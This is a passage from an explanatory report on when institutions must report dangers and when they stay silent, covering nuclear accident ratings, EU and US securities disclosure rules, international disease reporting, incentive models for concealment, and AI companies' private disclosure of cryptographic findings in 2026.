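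Reporting first and withdrawing the report later would work less well for a stock market, because an investor who sells shares after an alarming announcement can't undo the sale when the company withdraws it. A plant can also abuse withdrawal, because it does the analysis used to justify withdrawing the report. The NRC has inspectors stationed at the plants who can question the engineers' reasoning, but a regulator without such staff would have to rely more on the company's own analysis.

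### Provisional ratings and Fukushima

A country can label an early INES rating provisional and correct it later, but it can't quietly withdraw a wrong one because ratings are public. The IAEA wants countries to issue provisional ratings promptly because the media and the public will speculate if officials say nothing.

Japan followed this procedure after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The regulator provisionally rated the accident Level 4 on 12 March. It raised the rating for three reactors to Level 5 on 18 March, and on 12 April it rated the whole accident Level 7. By then the regulator estimated that the plant had released the equivalent of about 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131, more than seven times the amount needed for Level 7.

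The early ratings were too low partly because provisional ratings don't account for what may happen next. When the accident was rated Level 4 on 12 March, most of the release was still to come, so the rating was a poor guide to how severe the accident would become.

The last increase misled people in the opposite way. Most of the radioactive material had escaped in March, and the plant was releasing much less by 12 April, so officials had to explain that a jump of two levels did not mean the accident was getting worse. A member of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission told reporters that rating the accident Level 7 immediately could have caused panic. Such remarks encourage people to suspect that officials chose the earlier numbers to keep the public calm.

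It is hard to say how much the ratings alone reduced trust, because the public had other reasons for anger, including that the plant owner did not acknowledge until May that fuel had melted. But a provisional rating is more likely to stay credible after a correction if it states how far it might move. "At least Level 4, and possibly Level 7 if cooling is not restored" would have given residents more warning than "Level 4" alone, and would have made a later rise look less like a retreat.

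### Why the SEC's staff rejected a fixed percentage

The simplest way to remove doubt is to set a numerical threshold. Many accountants and managers used a rule of thumb that errors in company accounts were immaterial if they were below 5%. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, published in 1999, the SEC's staff accepted the 5% figure as a first step but rejected it as a substitute for judging whether the error would matter to a reasonable investor.

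Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $100 million. It earns $98 million, and a $2 million accounting error raises the reported figure to match the forecast. The error is only about 2% of earnings, but it hides the company's failure to meet the forecast. The bulletin lists this among the reasons a small error may be material. Others are that the error turns a loss into a profit, increases managers' pay or conceals an unlawful transaction.

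Without a cut-off, investors are more likely to hear about small errors with large implications. However, the company has to think harder, which takes time, and the focal points' answers suggest that honest people can differ widely when a criterion has no number attached. A percentage does less harm when companies use it to decide what to examine more closely than when they use it as an excuse to stop looking. Regulators could also make everything above a percentage reportable and require judgement about everything below it.

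### Events with no single moment

People may disagree about whether an accounting error of a given size matters. Other events become important gradually, and the doubt is about when they crossed the threshold. The best-known European example is *Markus Geltl v Daimler AG* (2012), a Court of Justice case about a chief executive's slow departure from the carmaker Daimler.

Jürgen Schrempp, who chaired Daimler's management board, began thinking about leaving early after a shareholders' meeting in April 2005. He told the chairman of the supervisory board on 17 May, and other board members learned of the plan over the next ten weeks. By 10 July the company was drafting a press release. A committee of the supervisory board decided on 27 July to recommend his early departure, and the full board approved it the next morning. Daimler then announced it, and its share price rose sharply. Investors who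 had already sold sued because they believed Daimler should have told them sooner.

A German court had considered only the final outcome, Schrempp's departure, and found that it became likely enough on the evening of 27 July to count as inside information. The Court of Justice held that an intermediate step can itself be inside information if it is specific enough and likely to affect the share price. The judges reasoned that insiders could otherwise profit from knowing about the step while everyone else waited for the result. They added that the result of one process may be a step in a larger one, so a rule that ignored steps could delay disclosure for a long time.

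The table shows when each approach could have required Daimler to speak, leaving aside any lawful delay.

| What triggers disclosure | Date in the Daimler case | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| An intermediate step that is significant in itself | Possibly as early as 17 May | Early warning, but of a plan that might fall through |
| An outcome that has become likely enough | The evening of 27 July, according to the German court | Fewer false alarms, but someone must estimate the odds |
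| The final decision | The morning of 28 July | Almost no false alarms and no early warning |

The German judges also asked how likely a future event must be to trigger disclosure. The Court of Justice required a "realistic prospect", which is less than a high probability but more than a bare possibility. It refused to lower that standard for events with larger effects. The US Supreme Court had taken the opposite view in *Basic v. Levinson*.

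Under the European reasoning, inside information must be both precise and likely to affect the price. The size of an event's effect counts only toward the second condition, so a large effect can't make up for a lack of precision. Companies therefore don't have to publish every remote possibility of catastrophe, but this is a poor rule for early warning, because the events people most want to hear about in advance are often unlikely ones with enormous effects.

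### The EU's new rule for gradual events

The EU later wrote the *Geltl* approach into its Market Abuse Regulation. As soon as a step became inside information, insiders could not trade on it and the company had to publish it, unless the company met the conditions for a lawful delay. *Protracted Processes and the Timing of Disclosure After the Listing Act* (Annunziata, 2026) describes companies as systematically delaying disclosure as a result, although those in some countries did so much more than those in others.

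The Listing Act, a package of EU reforms to make stock markets more attractive to companies, separated the duty to disclose inside information from the duty not to trade on it. Since 5 June 2026, a company in a "protracted process" has had to publish only the final event (Tricot, Hutter and colleagues, *EU MAR and UK MAR*, 2026). Insiders still may not trade on the intermediate steps. The company must keep those steps confidential, and if they leak, it must make an announcement as soon as possible.

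The rule comes with a list of 35 such processes and the final event for each. For the purchase of another company, the final event is typically the signing of the binding agreement. Annunziata observes that every entry depends on a formal act, such as a board decision or an official notification. Companies spent about six weeks under the new rule before the official list was in force. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.4.2026 supplementing Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2026) brings the list into force on the third day after publication, and Ganado's *Publication of EU delegated regulations supplementing the Market Abuse Regulation* gives the publication date as 16 July.

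Under the new rule, Daimler's announcement on 28 July 2005 would probably have been on time, because the supervisory board's decision was the final event. Investors would not have been entitled to the ten weeks of warning that Geltl wanted.

Suppose ten chief executives tell their chairmen they may leave early, and six eventually do. If every company announces the first conversation, investors get ten early warnings, four of them wrong. If companies announce only the final decision, investors get six announcements, all correct but late. Ferrarini and Gargantini (2026), in *Inside Information in Protracted Processes after the Listing Act*, say the reform favours reliable information over prices that reflect the latest news. They add that enforcing the ban on insider trading becomes more important, because insiders may now hold unpublished information for longer.

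Investors may lose little in practice, because many companies were already delaying disclosure, but regulators may lose more. A company had to tell its regulator when it delayed disclosure, and Ferrarini and Gargantini note that having to give reasons could make companies examine those reasons more carefully. Companies no longer need the delay procedure for intermediate steps, so regulators also lose a record of how long companies withheld information.

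The new rule also leaves doubt, because companies now have to decide whether something is a protracted process. The European Commission defines one as a series of steps, spread over time, that the company itself must perform "at least in part" to reach an intended result. Annunziata argues for reading this broadly, so that a licence application counts even though an authority makes the decision. If a change happens slowly but the company performs none of the steps, the old rule still applies, and the company must publish the change as soon as it becomes inside information. Ferrarini and Gargantini question the reason for treating such outside developments differently and find it unclear how a parent company should treat events at its subsidiaries.

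A single process can also have more than one reportable event. Some respondents to the European Commission's consultation wanted companies seeking an authority's approval to wait for its final decision before disclosing anything. The Commission refused and kept the application as a reportable event. A company that applies to sell a new product may therefore have to announce the application and later the decision, if each is likely to move the share price. Investors get some warning before the outcome. Because each announcement is tied to a dated document, the company does not have to estimate its chances of approval.

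## Why do those who must report stay silent, and what changes that?

Some people know that an event crossed a reporting threshold and still say nothing, usually because they expect to lose more by reporting it than by keeping quiet. Honest officials can also disagree about whether an event crossed the threshold.

### When does reporting pay?

Suppose a company finds a fault in its product that the law requires it to report. Reporting will cost it C, mostly in lost sales, and bring it help worth B. If it stays silent, there is a probability q that someone else finds out. The company then pays a penalty P and suffers a further loss L because people trust it less. A company that considers only its own costs will report when

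q(P + L) > C − B

The left side is the expected cost of silence, and the right side is the net cost of reporting. If C is 100, P and L add up to 300 and nobody offers help, the company reports only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. Help worth 40 cuts the net cost of reporting to 60, so the company reports if the chance is above one in five. To get the same result from punishment alone, a regulator would have to raise the cost of discovery from 300 to 500.

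The model is crude and leaves out two losses. First, a company whose secret comes out will probably lose the 100 in sales as well, and adding that to the cost of discovery lowers the first threshold from one in three to one in four. Second, silence can cost a company money before anyone finds out, because buyers may avoid a company they merely suspect. If suspicion already costs the company 60, reporting costs only 40 more, and a 14% chance of discovery is enough to justify reporting.

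### Choosing not to look

The model assumes the company already knows about the fault, but a company can often avoid finding out. Suppose the chance of discovery is 40%. A company that knows about the fault faces an expected cost of 120 if it hides the fault and 100 if it reports, so it reports. If it had never run the test, it could plead ignorance, and discovery might cost it only 60, for an expected cost of 24. Doubling the penalty for concealment would not affect this company, because it knows of no fault to conceal. AI developers can avoid finding out in the same way if they alone decide which dangerous abilities to test for.

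*Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) formally models a government that first decides how much to spend on looking for disease, then whether to tell the WHO what it finds. If the government expects to suffer for reporting, it has a reason to spend less on looking. But this is also risky, because an undetected local outbreak can grow into an epidemic too large to hide.

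The model implies that donors' money for disease surveillance mostly replaces money the government would have spent anyway, unless the grant is larger than the government's own budget. A donor can insist that its own doctors do the testing, which prevents the government from hiding the results, but a government that fears those results may then test less itself.

Laxminarayan and Malani also think health agencies pay too little attention to false alarms. A false alarm brings trade restrictions and medical help that the country doesn't need. Governments will therefore report more readily if their tests rarely give false alarms, so a more specific test can make the whole reporting system more sensitive.

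### What countries lose by reporting

When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. Laxminarayan and Malani estimate that Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health care and lost work.

The IHR are meant to discourage such reactions, but have had limited success. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) reports that close to a quarter of countries imposed trade or travel barriers against the WHO's advice during the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak. It warns that the WHO can unintentionally provoke barriers by declaring an international emergency. A health minister deciding whether to notify the WHO therefore can't promise colleagues that other countries will behave reasonably.

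### Meningitis reports from 54 African countries

Two policy changes affecting Africa came close to testing the model. One made reporting meningitis more harmful to the reporting country, and the other made it more beneficial. In 1987 the disease spread among pilgrims on the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, and from 1988 Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55 in 1987, more than many pilgrims could afford. Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where meningitis was common, so a government that reported an outbreak could make the journey harder for its citizens.

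The second change followed a large epidemic in 1996. The WHO set up a group to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show that weekly cases had passed an epidemic threshold, so a country had to report its cases to get the vaccine.

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined how many of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases each year. It used measles reports from the same countries as a comparison, because neither policy concerned measles. The table shows the yearly change, in percentage points, in the share of countries reporting, relative to the 1980–1987 trend.

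| Period | Meningitis | Measles | Meningitis relative to measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi vaccination rule, 1989–1995 | −5.0 | −1.6 | −3.4 |
| Vaccine for countries that reported, 1997–2002 | +6.2 | −0.4 | +6.6 |

Both meningitis results are statistically significant, and neither measles result is. Comparing the two diseases weakens the first meningitis result, which then passes only a looser test of significance, but slightly strengthens the second.

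Most of the countries that stopped reporting after 1988 lay outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of large epidemics. A government outside the belt could claim to have no meningitis more plausibly than one inside it, because it had reported few cases before. In the model's terms, countries stopped reporting where q was low.

Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that if the Saudi rule had simply reduced the disease by getting more people vaccinated, reporting should have fallen just as much in the countries with the most cases, and it didn't. The vaccine supplies should also have reduced reporting, but it rose. The WHO introduced a standard reporting method at the same time as the supplies, which could explain some of the rise, but that method should have helped most inside the belt, and reporting rose more outside it.

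The researchers caution that this kind of study cannot prove causation. Both policies also followed unusually large epidemics, and the number of countries reporting peaked in 1987, so some decline was likely anyway. The evidence that help encourages reporting is better than the evidence that the Saudi rule discouraged it.

### Unable or unwilling

In *Concealing Disease* (2019), Worsnop found evidence that countries report outbreaks late partly because they are unwilling to report, not just because they are unable to. She used a dataset on how promptly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. International programmes to speed up reporting mostly pay for laboratories, staff and training, on the assumption that inability causes the delay. Worsnop concludes that better surveillance may not be enough unless reporting also does governments less economic and political harm.

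Officials lower down the chain mention both problems. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, surveyed 56 people trained in field epidemiology who worked in 19 countries and territories. Half rated a lack of staff as a high-impact barrier, more than for any other barrier. About 71% rated training in what to report and how as a high-impact enabler. In follow-up interviews with 16 of them, fears of harm to the economy and to reputations also came up.

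The respondents were volunteers, and telling a researcher that the office is short of staff is easier than saying that a superior wanted an outbreak kept quiet. The two explanations also overlap, because a ministry that doesn't want to find outbreaks can understaff its surveillance office, and an outsider will then see only a lack of capacity.

### Bad news in the stock market

Researchers can't see what managers know, so they look for signs of delay in share prices. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, reasoned that if managers leak good news early and hold back bad news, prices should move more on bad announcements than on good ones. They found this pattern and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news. But the pattern might also arise because investors react more strongly to losses.

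In *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019) describe the earlier evidence as conflicting. They treat unusually heavy betting against a company's shares as a sign that its managers have unpublished bad news, and find that companies with more of this betting disclosed less bad news.

Companies have four business days to report most events on Form 8-K, but they can choose when to file within that period. In *Are managers strategic in reporting non-earnings news?*, Segal and Segal studied filings from 2005 to 2013 and found that companies tended to file negative news after trading hours. In an earlier draft, *The Opportunistic Reporting of Material Events* (2013), they found that companies with publicly traded shares were more likely to delay negative news and to release it on the last day of the week.

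Another tactic is to distract investors with good news. *How Companies Distract Investors When Disclosing Bad News* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) summarises a study of 49,652 filings, which found that companies filing bad news were 7% more likely than others to put out unrelated good news at the same time. All these tactics reduce C without breaking the deadline.

Cyberattacks offer more direct evidence, because hackers or customers sometimes reveal an attack that the company had kept quiet. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares these cases with attacks that companies disclosed themselves, using data from 2010 to 2015. Shares fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack and by 3.56% in the month after outsiders exposed one.

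The researchers think the hidden attacks were worse, because companies' own damage estimates and a separate severity index gave the same result. Investors may instead have been punishing the concealment. The researchers estimate that managers disclosed an attack once there was a 40% chance that investors already believed it had happened. This threshold is similar to q in the model, although it measures belief rather than proof. The whole study period predates the SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks, so companies may behave differently now.

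The people who decide to stay silent can also profit from it. In a second study, which they describe on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the same three researchers examined 192 attacks on 120 companies. In 33 cases the company withheld the news until an outsider discovered the attack. Their top officers sold unusual amounts of stock before investors found out, while other insiders did not. The researchers found no such selling in the 101 cases where companies disclosed the attack themselves. In states that clearly required companies to report breaches to the state's attorney general, managers were less likely to withhold news and trade on it. The sample of hidden attacks is small, but the result suggests that a clear duty to tell one official can change behaviour even before the public hears anything.

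Insiders also profit from delays that the law allows. In *The 8-K Trading Gap*, Cohen, Jackson and Mitts (2015) collected 15,419 Form 8-Ks for which insiders had traded between the event and the filing. These trades beat the market by 0.42% on average, and by 1.63% when insiders bought shares on the open market. When companies took the full four days allowed, the average gain on such purchases rose to 1.95%, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives.

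The researchers did not claim that any of these trades was illegal. In January 2020 the US House of Representatives voted 384 to 7 for a bill to close the gap, as Mondaq reported. Anyone who sets a reporting deadline should expect some people to profit from the delay it allows, and should restrict those people's trading during that time.

### What outsiders can detect

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff first suspected their own reactor. Swedish officials worked out that the radioactive material had come from the east and questioned Moscow. That evening Soviet television broadcast a brief statement admitting an accident.

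The model predicts that the Soviet government would have reported the release at once, because one that large was almost certain to be noticed abroad. But the model assumes a single decision-maker who knows the facts. In fact, the plant's managers at first told their superiors that the reactor was intact, and officials throughout the system had learned to treat accidents as secrets.

In 2017 outsiders again detected a release that nobody had announced, when monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that comes from used nuclear fuel. Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues assembled about 1,300 measurements in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019) and concluded that the source was probably a reprocessing plant in Russia's southern Urals, possibly the Mayak complex. The data came from 176 stations in 29 countries,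 according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*.

The researchers relied heavily on data from Romania, where several dozen sites took readings several times a day, while most European stations reported weekly. According to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*, the Romanian readings showed a short-lived plume crossing the country westward between 29 September and 3 October. Four sites within 20 kilometres of Mayak had recorded high concentrations in the last week of September.

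No one has admitted responsibility for the release. An inquiry with Russian participation met twice in 2018 but did not reach a verified explanation, according to The Watchers (2019). Nuclear Engineering International noted that no Russian nuclear site, including Mayak, had reported an incident by the time Masson and colleagues published in July 2019. Even if the material did come from Mayak, Russia could argue that the Early Notification Convention did not apply, because the amounts that reached other countries were too small to endanger anyone there.

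Outsiders can thus establish that something happened, and roughly where, without learning what went wrong. But they need something to measure, and a new capability in an unreleased AI model leaves no physical trace like the one detected in the air over Romania.

### A duty to answer

SARS appeared in Guangdong in November 2002, and provincial officials reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia to the national health ministry that month. China told the WHO only in early February 2003 and kept WHO teams out of the province until April, according to Laxminarayan and Malani. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing International Infectious Disease Outbreaks to Protect Public Health* describes how news had already got out through phone and internet messages from Guangdong and reports on ProMED, an online network for disease alerts. These led the WHO to question the Chinese government, which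 then acknowledged the outbreak.

The revised IHR turned this improvised method into a rule. Under Article 9, the WHO may use information from sources other than governments, but it must try to verify the information with the country concerned. Article 10 gives that country 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request. If the country refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries if the danger justifies it. A government can then no longer keep the event secret by staying silent, and it loses the chance to give its own account if it doesn't answer.

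There is some evidence that this works. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks in global health surveillance systems associated with country transparency?* compares the dates of ProMED and WHO reports. The researchers link the adoption of the revised IHR to a smaller gap between the two, but warn that a sharp drop in 2003 may have distorted their results.

Countries also send many more notices of animal disease than they used to. *Analysing WAHIS Animal Health Immediate Notifications to Understand Global Reporting Trends* lists the World Organisation for Animal Health's follow-up of rumours as one possible reason. Better laboratories, more training and more disease could also explain the rise, so it is hard to say how much the follow-up contributed.

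COVID-19 tested the rule in China, whose earlier silence had prompted it. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website, and the WHO's monitoring service picked up a ProMED post about the same cluster. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January, later than Article 10 allows.

China maintains that it informed the WHO promptly. Its critics reply that posting a notice on a city's website does not count as notifying the WHO. The WHO added to the confusion by describing the notice as a report from Wuhan in its first detailed chronology. It later clarified that its own staff had found the notice.

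The WHO knew of the cluster within hours of the notice, so in that respect the system worked well. But it could not learn from websites and ProMED whether the virus was spreading from person to person. That information had to come from doctors and laboratories in Wuhan, and Chinese officials did not publicly confirm such spread until 20 January. Talwar and colleagues write that local delays in reporting the outbreak and its extent set back the global response by several weeks.

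The recipient of a report also has to act on it. In 2014 HealthMap, a tool that scans online sources for signs of disease, detected haemorrhagic fever in West Africa nine days before the WHO announced the Ebola epidemic. The WHO waited until August to declare an international emergency, when about 1,000 people had already died.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Sometimes the only evidence of a secret is inside a building. In July 2000, an employee of a General Electric subsidiary that inspected reactors for the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) sent a signed letter to Japan's nuclear safety agency. He alleged that TEPCO had falsified reports about cracks at its Fukushima Daiichi plant.

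The agency responded badly. It asked TEPCO to check, and TEPCO replied the same day that it could not confirm the problems. Inspectors visited in September and found nothing. In December the agency sent TEPCO documents naming the informant, according to The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002). The public learned of the affair only in August 2002. Takeo Hiranuma, the responsible minister, conceded that two years was too long, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector*.

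TEPCO then reviewed 29 suspected cases and judged that its staff had acted improperly in 16. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* describes how staff repaired a cracked emergency cooling pipe with clamps and painted the clamps black to hide them. At another reactor, they used a metal plate to hide cracks from government inspectors. In several cases, staff reported a crack but falsified the date they had found it. When a reporting deadline runs from discovery, a regulator needs a way to check the discovery date.

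According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, TEPCO said that its maintenance staff mainly wanted to finish inspections and restart their reactors on schedule. TEPCO said they had also come to believe that they need not report problems that did not affect safety, and they judged for themselves which problems did. TEPCO maintained that none of the 29 cases raised a safety issue, but the agency thought that six might involve a failure to meet technical requirements. It found no problem in 14 others, which it attributed to differences of technical opinion between TEPCO and General Electric.

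Inspectors who work at a plant every day, as the NRC's do in the United States, are harder to fool than visitors, because staff can prepare a reactor for one inspection but can't easily keep up a pretence all year. Even so, the resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio missed acid damage to the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The acid had eaten almost through the lid before workers found the damage in 2002.

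A whistleblower can direct inspectors to the right place but takes a large personal risk, as the leak of the TEPCO informant's name shows. US securities law tries to compensate for this risk by giving informants between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their tip leads to SEC penalties above $1 million. In the model this raises q, because every employee who knows the secret has a reason to reveal it. But the reward comes out of the penalty, so an employee who reports a danger that is not an offence receives nothing.

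### Penalties and amnesties

Raising the penalty has little effect if discovery is unlikely. TEPCO later found nearly 200 more falsifications, dating from 1977 to 2002, but was likely to escape punishment because a three-year time limit had expired, according to Dawn. Staff who hid a crack in 1980 needed to keep it secret for only a few years to avoid punishment.

Penalties are even harder to use against countries. Laxminarayan and Malani point out that the WHO can usually prove that a government hid an outbreak only after it has become an epidemic. By then, other countries will already have restricted trade and travel, so further sanctions would add little, and few governments would want to punish a population during an epidemic. Donors could threaten to withdraw aid instead, but this raises the same moral objection.

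An amnesty changes C instead of P. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in US aviation. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. The many reports it has received show that people will admit mistakes when it is safe to do so, though nobody can count the mistakes they still don't report. The scheme would not have helped much at TEPCO, where the concealment was deliberate and helped the company keep to its schedule.

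Laxminarayan and Malani propose using suspicion as a further source of pressure. Suppose four countries have yearly outbreak risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and foreign buyers can't tell them apart. The buyers will treat each as a 25% risk, so the two safest countries gain by inviting the WHO to audit them. Buyers then know that the other two average 35%, so the 30% country also wants an audit, which leaves only the riskiest country under suspicion. This result is theoretical and depends on auditors catching every outbreak and buyers reacting as sensibly as the model assumes.

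### Help for those who report

Of these remedies, helping those who report has the best evidence, which comes from the meningitis study. The vaccine scheme was well designed because it gave countries something they needed in the outbreak and required them to show that cases had passed a threshold, which made it harder to get vaccine with an invented report.

Animal health officials use a similar approach. A farmer who reports sick birds may lose the whole flock to a cull, so the World Organisation for Animal Health advises governments on how to compensate owners. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Infectious Disease Movement in a Borderless World* (2010), the organisation has also set up a vaccine bank that lets countries start vaccinating birds against avian influenza without first finding money and a supplier.

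Laxminarayan and Malani note that a country with ample medical resources has less reason to report an outbreak to get assistance. To persuade such a country, the WHO would have to offer something that money can't easily buy, such as a credible assurance to the country's trading partners that its exports are safe.

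## When may a report be kept from the public?

A government that reports an outbreak loses less if the report stays private for a while, because foreign buyers can't react to it yet. Secrecy can also protect other people. If a company publishes details of an attack before fixing the vulnerability, other hackers may exploit it. Telling an authority and telling the public are therefore separate steps, and finance, public health and nuclear safety each have rules for the time between them.

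### A delay that only the Attorney General can grant

A US company that has judged a cyberattack material can't extend its own deadline for filing under Item 1.05, even if publication would help the attackers. Only the Attorney General can allow a delay, by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The risk has to come from the disclosure rather than the attack, so even a devastating attack on a chain of hospitals might not qualify. A modest attack might qualify if it exploited a flaw that nobody could yet fix.

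| Period | Maximum length | What the Attorney General must find |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | A substantial risk to national security or public safety |
| Second | 30 days | The risk continues |
| Third | 60 days | Extraordinary circumstances, and a continuing risk to national security |

After those 120 days, only the SEC can grant more time. If the Attorney General decides earlier that the risk has passed, the company has four business days to file. Requesting a delay does not extend the deadline, so a company that has had no answer by then must file. Companies apply through the FBI, which rejects requests not made immediately after the company decides that the attack is material.

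At least two companies have obtained a delay. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers. The Department of Justice approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, and AT&T filed on 12 July, twelve weeks after the discovery. For comparison, Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) counts 26 companies that had filed under Item 1.05, with a median of 4.5 business days between detecting an attack and filing.

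The other company, F5, makes equipment that directs traffic on corporate and government networks. In August 2025 it discovered that state-backed hackers had stolen some of its source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. It disclosed the theft in a filing in October and released a set of fixes the same day. This is the best case for a delay, because F5's customers could install the fixes as soon as they learned of the theft.

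According to Debevoise, SEC staff later questioned why AT&T had used Item 1.05, since the company had not determined whether the attack was likely to be material. AT&T may therefore have obtained permission to delay a report it was not yet required to file.

The main protection against abuse is that the company needs the Attorney General's permission to delay a report. The Attorney General is not neutral either, since investigators often prefer secrecy, but the time limits bind the government as well as the company. Outsiders usually learn of a delay only if the company mentions it when it finally files, so there may have been more delays than are publicly known.

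### Delays that companies grant themselves

In the EU, a listed company can delay publishing inside information without asking anyone's permission if it meets three conditions in the Market Abuse Regulation. Two of them are that immediate publication must be likely to harm the company's legitimate interests, for instance by wrecking merger talks, and that the company must be able to keep the information confidential.

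The remaining condition used to be that the delay was not likely to mislead the public. Since June 2026 the test has been narrower, and the information must not contradict the company's latest public statement on the same matter. Suppose a carmaker announces in March that a new model will go on sale by Christmas, then learns in May that it won't. It can't delay disclosing that, though it could if it had never announced a date.

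The delay has no fixed time limit. The company must publish as soon as it no longer meets one of the conditions, most obviously if the information leaks. A rumour also ends the delay if it is accurate enough to show that the information is no longer confidential. After publishing, the company must tell its regulator that it delayed and explain in writing how it met the conditions, although in some countries it must explain only if asked. The regulator therefore checks the decision after the delay is over, and relies largely on the company's own account.

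Banks can use a stricter procedure when the reason for secrecy is the stability of the financial system. For example, a bank that announces it is short of cash might cause a run. It may delay the announcement only if its regulator agrees beforehand, and the regulator must review the delay at least once a week. The stricter procedure is sensible because a failing bank is a poor judge of whether secrecy serves the public, whereas a company is well placed to judge whether publicity would ruin its merger.

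### What the WHO may pass on

When a country notifies the WHO of an outbreak or consults it about one, Article 11 of the IHR restricts what the WHO may do with the information. It may use the information to verify and assess the event and to help the country. Unless the country agrees, it may not make the information generally available to other countries until at least one of these conditions is met:

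- The Director-General has declared an international emergency.
- The WHO has confirmed that the disease has spread internationally.
- There is evidence that measures to stop the spread are unlikely to work, or that the country lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- Travel or trade that the disease may affect calls for immediate international controls.

The WHO decides whether a condition is met. It must consult the country first, but the country has no veto.

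In the invented outbreak at the fruit-packing plant, the WHO would at first have to keep the ministry's notice largely to itself. If a similar case appeared across the border and the WHO confirmed the link, it could inform every government. The WHO may also publish what it has shared with governments if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. It informs governments through a secure website for national focal points, and the public through a bulletin called Disease Outbreak News. On 5 January 2020 it used both to report the pneumonia cases in Wuhan.

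Abuse is harder to check here than in the financial rules. Article 11 sets no date by which the WHO must reconsider keeping a notice secret, and a neighbouring country can't object to the secrecy of a notice it doesn't know about. However, the restriction doesn't cover what the WHO learns from the news media, so a country can't make a widely reported outbreak secret by notifying the WHO.

### Public ratings, private files

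According to the IAEA's manual, anyone can read the event descriptions, ratings and press releases on the INES website without registering, but only nominated and registered experts can open the technical documents. The manual gives no date or condition for releasing the technical documents, so they may stay private indefinitely.

Foreign experts with access to the technical files may notice a misleading public summary, but only for events that a country has chosen to post.

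How much detail the public needs depends on what people can do with it. When a radioactive source is lost, the IAEA recommends giving the public any information that would help identify it, such as its serial number. A scrap dealer who finds a metal cylinder can check it against the serial number, but would gain little from an engineering analysis of how the source went missing.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

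No comparable rule governed the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the frontier AI companies and the US government had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI models, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

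The public heard about this in a confusing order. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published research, done with AI, on a theoretical attack against new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. On Wednesday the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to those same standards faster, citing private disclosures by AI companies. Eight technology companies backed the call. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other government bodies also said that day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

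Even specialists had trouble understanding what had happened. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the NSA's advice to Anthropic's published research. Anthropic and OpenAI explained in a joint statement on Saturday 5 December that the private findings were unrelated to that research and did not affect the new standards. For three days, a network manager could reasonably have concluded that the government was recommending standards that AI had just weakened, and delayed adopting them. The companies could have corrected this on Wednesday without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

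They had better reasons to withhold the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Defenders lost little by not knowing the methods, because they need to replace the older encryption whatever its exact weakness. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. Prince could not give details, but he told companies enough to start work by advising people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, two widely used methods.

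The months of silence before December did more harm. If adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later, as the NSA has warned, everything sent with the older methods during those months may eventually be exposed. Because the discovery dates are still secret, outsiders cannot tell how much of the wait was necessary.

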